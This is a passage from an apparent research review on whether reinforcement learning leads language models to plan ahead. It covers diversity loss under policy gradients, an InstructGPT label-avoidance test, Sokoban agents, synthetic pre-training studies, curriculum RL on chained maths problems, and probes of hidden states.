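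They interpret the spans as an implicit blueprint that the model uses to keep a long response on course. They argue that a model must be able to predict its own later actions in order to act towards a goal, and that fixed points in the text make this easier.

A stock phrase would produce the same pattern. If a model ends most comparisons with the same sentence about choosing the right tool, that sentence will recur in the same place whether or not the model prepared it at the start of the response. The model may produce it only on reaching the end, because it usually ends comparisons that way.

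How often spans occur together provides a little more evidence. Suppose two spans each occur in 60% of the responses to one prompt. If they were unrelated, both would occur in 36% of responses. If both occurred in 55%, something would be linking them. All 100 responses start from the same hidden states at the end of the prompt, so the link would have to come through the text sampled so far. The first span might have led the model to prepare the second in advance, or it might only have made the second a natural thing to write once the model reached that point.

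Interventions could distinguish these possibilities. A researcher could cut the first span out of a response, let the model continue, and see whether the second still appears. If it does, the first span wasn't needed. If it doesn't, copying hidden states from the first span into a run with different wording would test whether those states lead the model to write the second. If the model is following a blueprint, the sentences between the spans should also lead up to the second more than they would by chance.

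### Why variety shrinks

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains how reinforcement learning can narrow a model's output without any planning. It studies a one-layer transformer that is given a start and a target in a network of 100 points and has to write a valid path between them. The model is first trained on example paths for about 20% of the start-target pairs.

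They prove that the best a model can do after that first stage is to match frequencies. The probability it gives each next point equals how often that point followed the same current point and target in the examples. This is hedging again, and it leaves the model with no guidance on combinations of current point and target that the examples don't include.

The paper then shows that policy gradient training has the same loss as ordinary training on the valid paths the model has just generated, if the reward is 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise and there is no KL penalty. The update itself is therefore no more far-sighted than imitation. The advantage comes from exploration, because the model finds correct paths that weren't in the original examples and learns from those too.

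A model's outputs become less varied during training, even after every path it trains on is correct. Suppose a model writes pandas and csv scripts equally often, and all of them work. In a batch of ten, it might write six with pandas. Training on those ten moves it towards 60% pandas, and it draws the next batch from the new proportions. Nothing pulls it back to 50%, so after enough batches one library will probably dominate by chance.

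In this case, the model commits to one way of writing without foresight, and its choice is not evidence that this way is better. A KL penalty slows the drift toward it, though Wang and colleagues find that the penalty can reduce accuracy.

The paper also studies Q-learning, which trains the model's score for each next point to match the reward still to come. When the only reward came at the end, the scores became biased. When the model instead received smaller rewards along the way, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for using a connection that doesn't exist, it learned the task and its outputs stayed varied. The loss of diversity therefore looks like a side effect of one family of methods.

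Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) give a second reason to think so in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*. They report that reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards hurts calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often things happen. Their alternative compares statistics of the model's complete outputs with those of real ones. They say it matched the accuracy of reinforcement learning without using any reward, and also improved next-token prediction. If these results hold more widely, a model can learn from its own long outputs without losing calibration.

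Narrowing could lead to real preparation, because a model that has settled on fewer courses of action might prepare each of them earlier. If a model uses csv in 40% of its scripts, early work for a csv call is wasted more often than not, but that work is nearly always useful if the model uses csv in 95% of them. None of these studies tests whether narrowing leads to earlier preparation.

### A test that couldn't tell

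In 2022, two researchers tested whether models trained on whole responses look ahead. They used InstructGPT, a series of OpenAI models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Their prompts asked the model to choose between two answers with equal probability. The answers had neutral labels, A and B, but one answer was offensive or false and the other was harmless. A model that anticipated having to write out the offensive answer might avoid its label.

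Across more than 1,000 prompts, three of the four InstructGPT models were biased against the offensive option's label. The base GPT-3 models showed no such bias, and neither did InstructGPT when the two options were equally harmless or equally offensive.

The researchers soon realized that this didn't show the planning they had hoped to find. Both answers were already in the prompt, so a model could avoid "A" because of the offensive words beside it, without planning what it would write next. They planned a follow-up to compare prompts that required the model to repeat the chosen answer with prompts that required only the label. If the model avoided "A" more often when it had to repeat the answer, that would be better evidence of planning.

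They also noted that OpenAI had trained most of these models to imitate human demonstrations and highly rated model outputs, rather than with reinforcement learning in the strict sense. The prompts were also less varied than one might expect from their number, since they combined about 32 sets of options with about 25 templates.

One critic argued that a plain language model would show the same avoidance if its prompt began by describing an assistant that never says anything offensive, because it would correctly predict that such an assistant doesn't choose the offensive option. If the plain model's behaviour counts as myopic, the critic argued, the same behaviour after reinforcement learning should too. Another critic suggested that RLHF, to a first approximation, finds predictions about later text that a model already makes and uses them in whatever way raises the reward fastest.

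A third objection was to the researchers' definition of a non-myopic model as one that would accept a worse prediction of the next token to do better on later ones. For a model with enough capacity, the best next-token probabilities under log loss are the same whether training counts one token or the whole passage, so predicting the next token less accurately would not improve later predictions. A model that deviates from those probabilities has become less accurate, which is what Li and colleagues later measured, but the deviation could have many causes besides foresight.

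The second critic's suggestion seems the most useful, that the model could already anticipate and the reward trains it to use this ability. Behaviour alone can't confirm this, because a model that first learned to anticipate during reinforcement learning would avoid the same labels.

### Sokoban agents that learned to plan from reward alone

Training with rewards can create planning in a network that had none. The clearest case comes from outside language models, in a network trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level impossible. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) repeated earlier work by training a small recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, to play the game. The network had 1.28 million parameters, no examples to imitate and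 no built-in search. Over 2 billion steps of play, it got a reward for pushing boxes onto targets and a small penalty for each move.

If the trained network plans, extra computation before it moves should help it. The researchers let it process the opening position several times before its first move. It solved more levels, and the benefit grew up to six extra steps and then levelled off. On levels it could solve only with the extra steps, it took longer to place the first three boxes but less time to place the fourth. It seems to have avoided placing boxes quickly in ways that would have made the level unsolvable later.

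The network sometimes walked in circles before doing anything useful. When the researchers gave it as many extra thinking steps as a circle would have taken, 82.39% of the circles disappeared. They conclude that the network had been circling to gain time to compute.

Researchers have also looked inside the network, which matters because extra computation could help in ways other than planning. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) looks for explicit plans, defined as complete sequences of future actions, and for their causal effect on what the network does. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) finds that many of the network's internal channels directly represent its tendency to move in a given direction, some for the next few moves and others for later ones. It also cites earlier work that used probes to find a representation of the plan that affected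 play. This evidence is much closer to the rhyme experiments than to anything yet shown for long programs.

The Sokoban results show that a reward at the end can be enough for a network to learn to plan, but not that it usually is, and it is doubtful how far they apply to language models. The network had an architecture suited to repeated computation, and it trained for an enormous number of steps on a single game in which a player without foresight gets stuck. A language model has already learned a great deal before reinforcement learning starts. If it can raise its reward by using some of that more often, training is less likely to produce a new way of planning.

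### Whether the planning was there before

To find out what each stage of training contributes, researchers need to know what was in the pre-training text, and for commercial models they don't. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, avoids this problem by training models from scratch on an artificial world. The model has to make a target item by combining materials over several turns. The recipes aren't in the prompt, so the model must have learned them in training. Short tasks take up to five steps, medium ones six to eight, and long ones nine or more.

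Success on long tasks depended heavily on the pre-training data. Models trained only on short and medium tasks knew each step separately, but they solved only 2.7% of long tasks in at least one of eight tries. Adding 5% of the available long examples raised this to 11.5%, and adding half of them raised it to 78.5%.

They also varied the quality of the examples. In the good ones, the written reasoning starts from the goal, looks up its recipe and works back to materials that are already in stock. In the poor ones, the reasoning says little more than that it is choosing from the inventory, and the choice is often useless. They then trained the models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common form of policy gradient that compares several attempts at the same task. The only reward was for finishing. The table gives average success over short, medium and long test tasks:

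| Pre-training examples | Before | After GRPO on short tasks | On medium tasks | On long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good only | 79.3% | 79.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| Good and poor, 4 types each | 26.1% | 36.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| 4 good types, 8 poor | 15.2% | 22.6% | 14.9% | 13.6% |

GRPO changed almost nothing when all the examples were good, because there was nothing to select. It helped considerably with an even mix of good and poor examples, but when most were poor, it helped only if the training tasks were short. Men and colleagues conclude that GRPO selects ways of planning that already exist in the pre-training data and earn more reward. The length of the written reasoning also moved towards that of the successful type.

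The failures in the last row occur at least partly because GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts. If every attempt at a long task fails, the rewards are all the same and the update is zero. The measured parameter updates are consistent with this, since they were zero at the start of some runs on long tasks.

A second method, on-policy distillation, did better for the models trained on mostly poor examples, raising their average success by about 18 to 19 percentage points. In this method, the model makes its own attempts while a stronger teacher model supplies its probabilities at every token. It also reduced the variety of the models' attempts, and it depends on having a good teacher.

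In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion about what a model can learn from a reward for the final answer alone. They chained grade-school maths problems so that each answer supplied a number in the next problem, and rewarded the model only for the last answer. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B on single problems first, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. Its accuracy rose from 35.06% to 58.51% on chains of two, and from 3.57% to 9.82% on chains of five.

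The order of training was essential. Training only on single problems barely helped with longer chains, and training only on chains of five or on a random mixture of lengths didn't help either. Before this training, the model solved 82.79% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 68.54% of chains of two, but it solved only about half that many. Motwani and colleagues infer that long chains require skills that single problems don't, such as keeping track of intermediate results, and that the model learned these skills from the curriculum. The trained model still outperformed other methods when each had 128 tries per problem, which they take as a sign of new ability.

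Men and colleagues distrust that kind of evidence. A model may contain a correct solution but produce it too rarely to be found in any practical number of tries. They also doubt that reinforcement learning raises the limit of what a model can do.

The formula for p* suggests that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Because p* is proportional to the starting probability p0(y), training with a KL penalty can only reweight texts the model could already have written. But almost any text has some probability. Suppose working solutions have a total probability of one in a million. At the optimum, that total rises to about 0.00015 with b = 0.2 and to 0.998 with b = 0.05. In the second case, training has only sharpened the model, but the model now reliably solves a problem it almost never solved before.

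The formula also assumes that training finds those solutions. A policy gradient can't reward a script the model never samples, and if the script has a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled, it takes about a million attempts to produce the first one. The curriculum avoids this problem by making chains of three common before introducing chains of four. In practice, whether training could reach the ability matters more than whether the model already had it.

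Long documents also pose a problem for the argument that reinforcement learning extends planning because it judges early choices by what comes much later. In *Breaking the Long Horizon*, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that, with GRPO, rewarding each segment separately worked better than giving a single reward for the whole document. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a general move from rewarding outcomes towards crediting individual steps. More local rewards put less pressure on a model to plan ahead, yet the results improve. A step-level grader could restore that pressure by judging how well each step sets up later ones.

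In both the item-making and the maths experiments, the models also wrote out their reasoning, which is explicit planning. When Men and colleagues trained models to choose actions without written reasoning, success on long tasks was 45.8 percentage points lower. Reinforcement learning may therefore improve results by teaching a model to write more useful plans, without changing how far ahead it plans in its hidden states.

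### Hidden states before and after

A more direct approach is to compare hidden states before and after reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues made one such comparison, over a very short range. They trained linear probes on the 28th of 32 layers in the base and RLHF versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, to predict the tokens each model would write one, two and three places beyond the next one. The probes on the RLHF model made better predictions.

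They attribute this to the RLHF model's text being more predictable. When they swapped the texts, the base model's states predicted the RLHF model's text better than the RLHF model's states predicted the base model's, so the advantage seems to come at least partly from the text. The chat version of Llama 2 had also trained on example answers before reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward.

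The same doubt applies to the stronger planning researchers found in instruction-tuned models. Those models may have learned to prepare more, or they may just write in a more regular way. On the counting task Parity, even a model trained on the task with reinforcement learning gave no readable sign of its answer when it had one digit left to count.

When training makes a model's output less varied, probe accuracy rises almost automatically. Suppose a model uses csv in 60% of its scripts before training and 95% afterwards. A probe that always predicts csv would go from 60% to 95% accuracy without using any information from the model's activations. A longer measured horizon after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that the model plans further ahead, unless the researcher controls for how predictable the text has become.

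One way to do that is to save copies of one model throughout reinforcement learning and run them all on the same fixed scripts, half of which use each library. The text is then equally predictable for every copy, so any difference between probes at the request or the import line has to come from the hidden states. The scripts should include some written by the untrained model and some by the trained one, because each copy will be more familiar with its own.

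Running the patching test with `groupby` and `rolling` on each copy would then show whether the later copies use the information the probes find. If patching changed which function the model wrote more often as training went on, with the import line and the code in between held fixed, reinforcement learning would have strengthened long-range preparation. If the only change was that the favoured library became more probable, training would have changed the model's preference between libraries.
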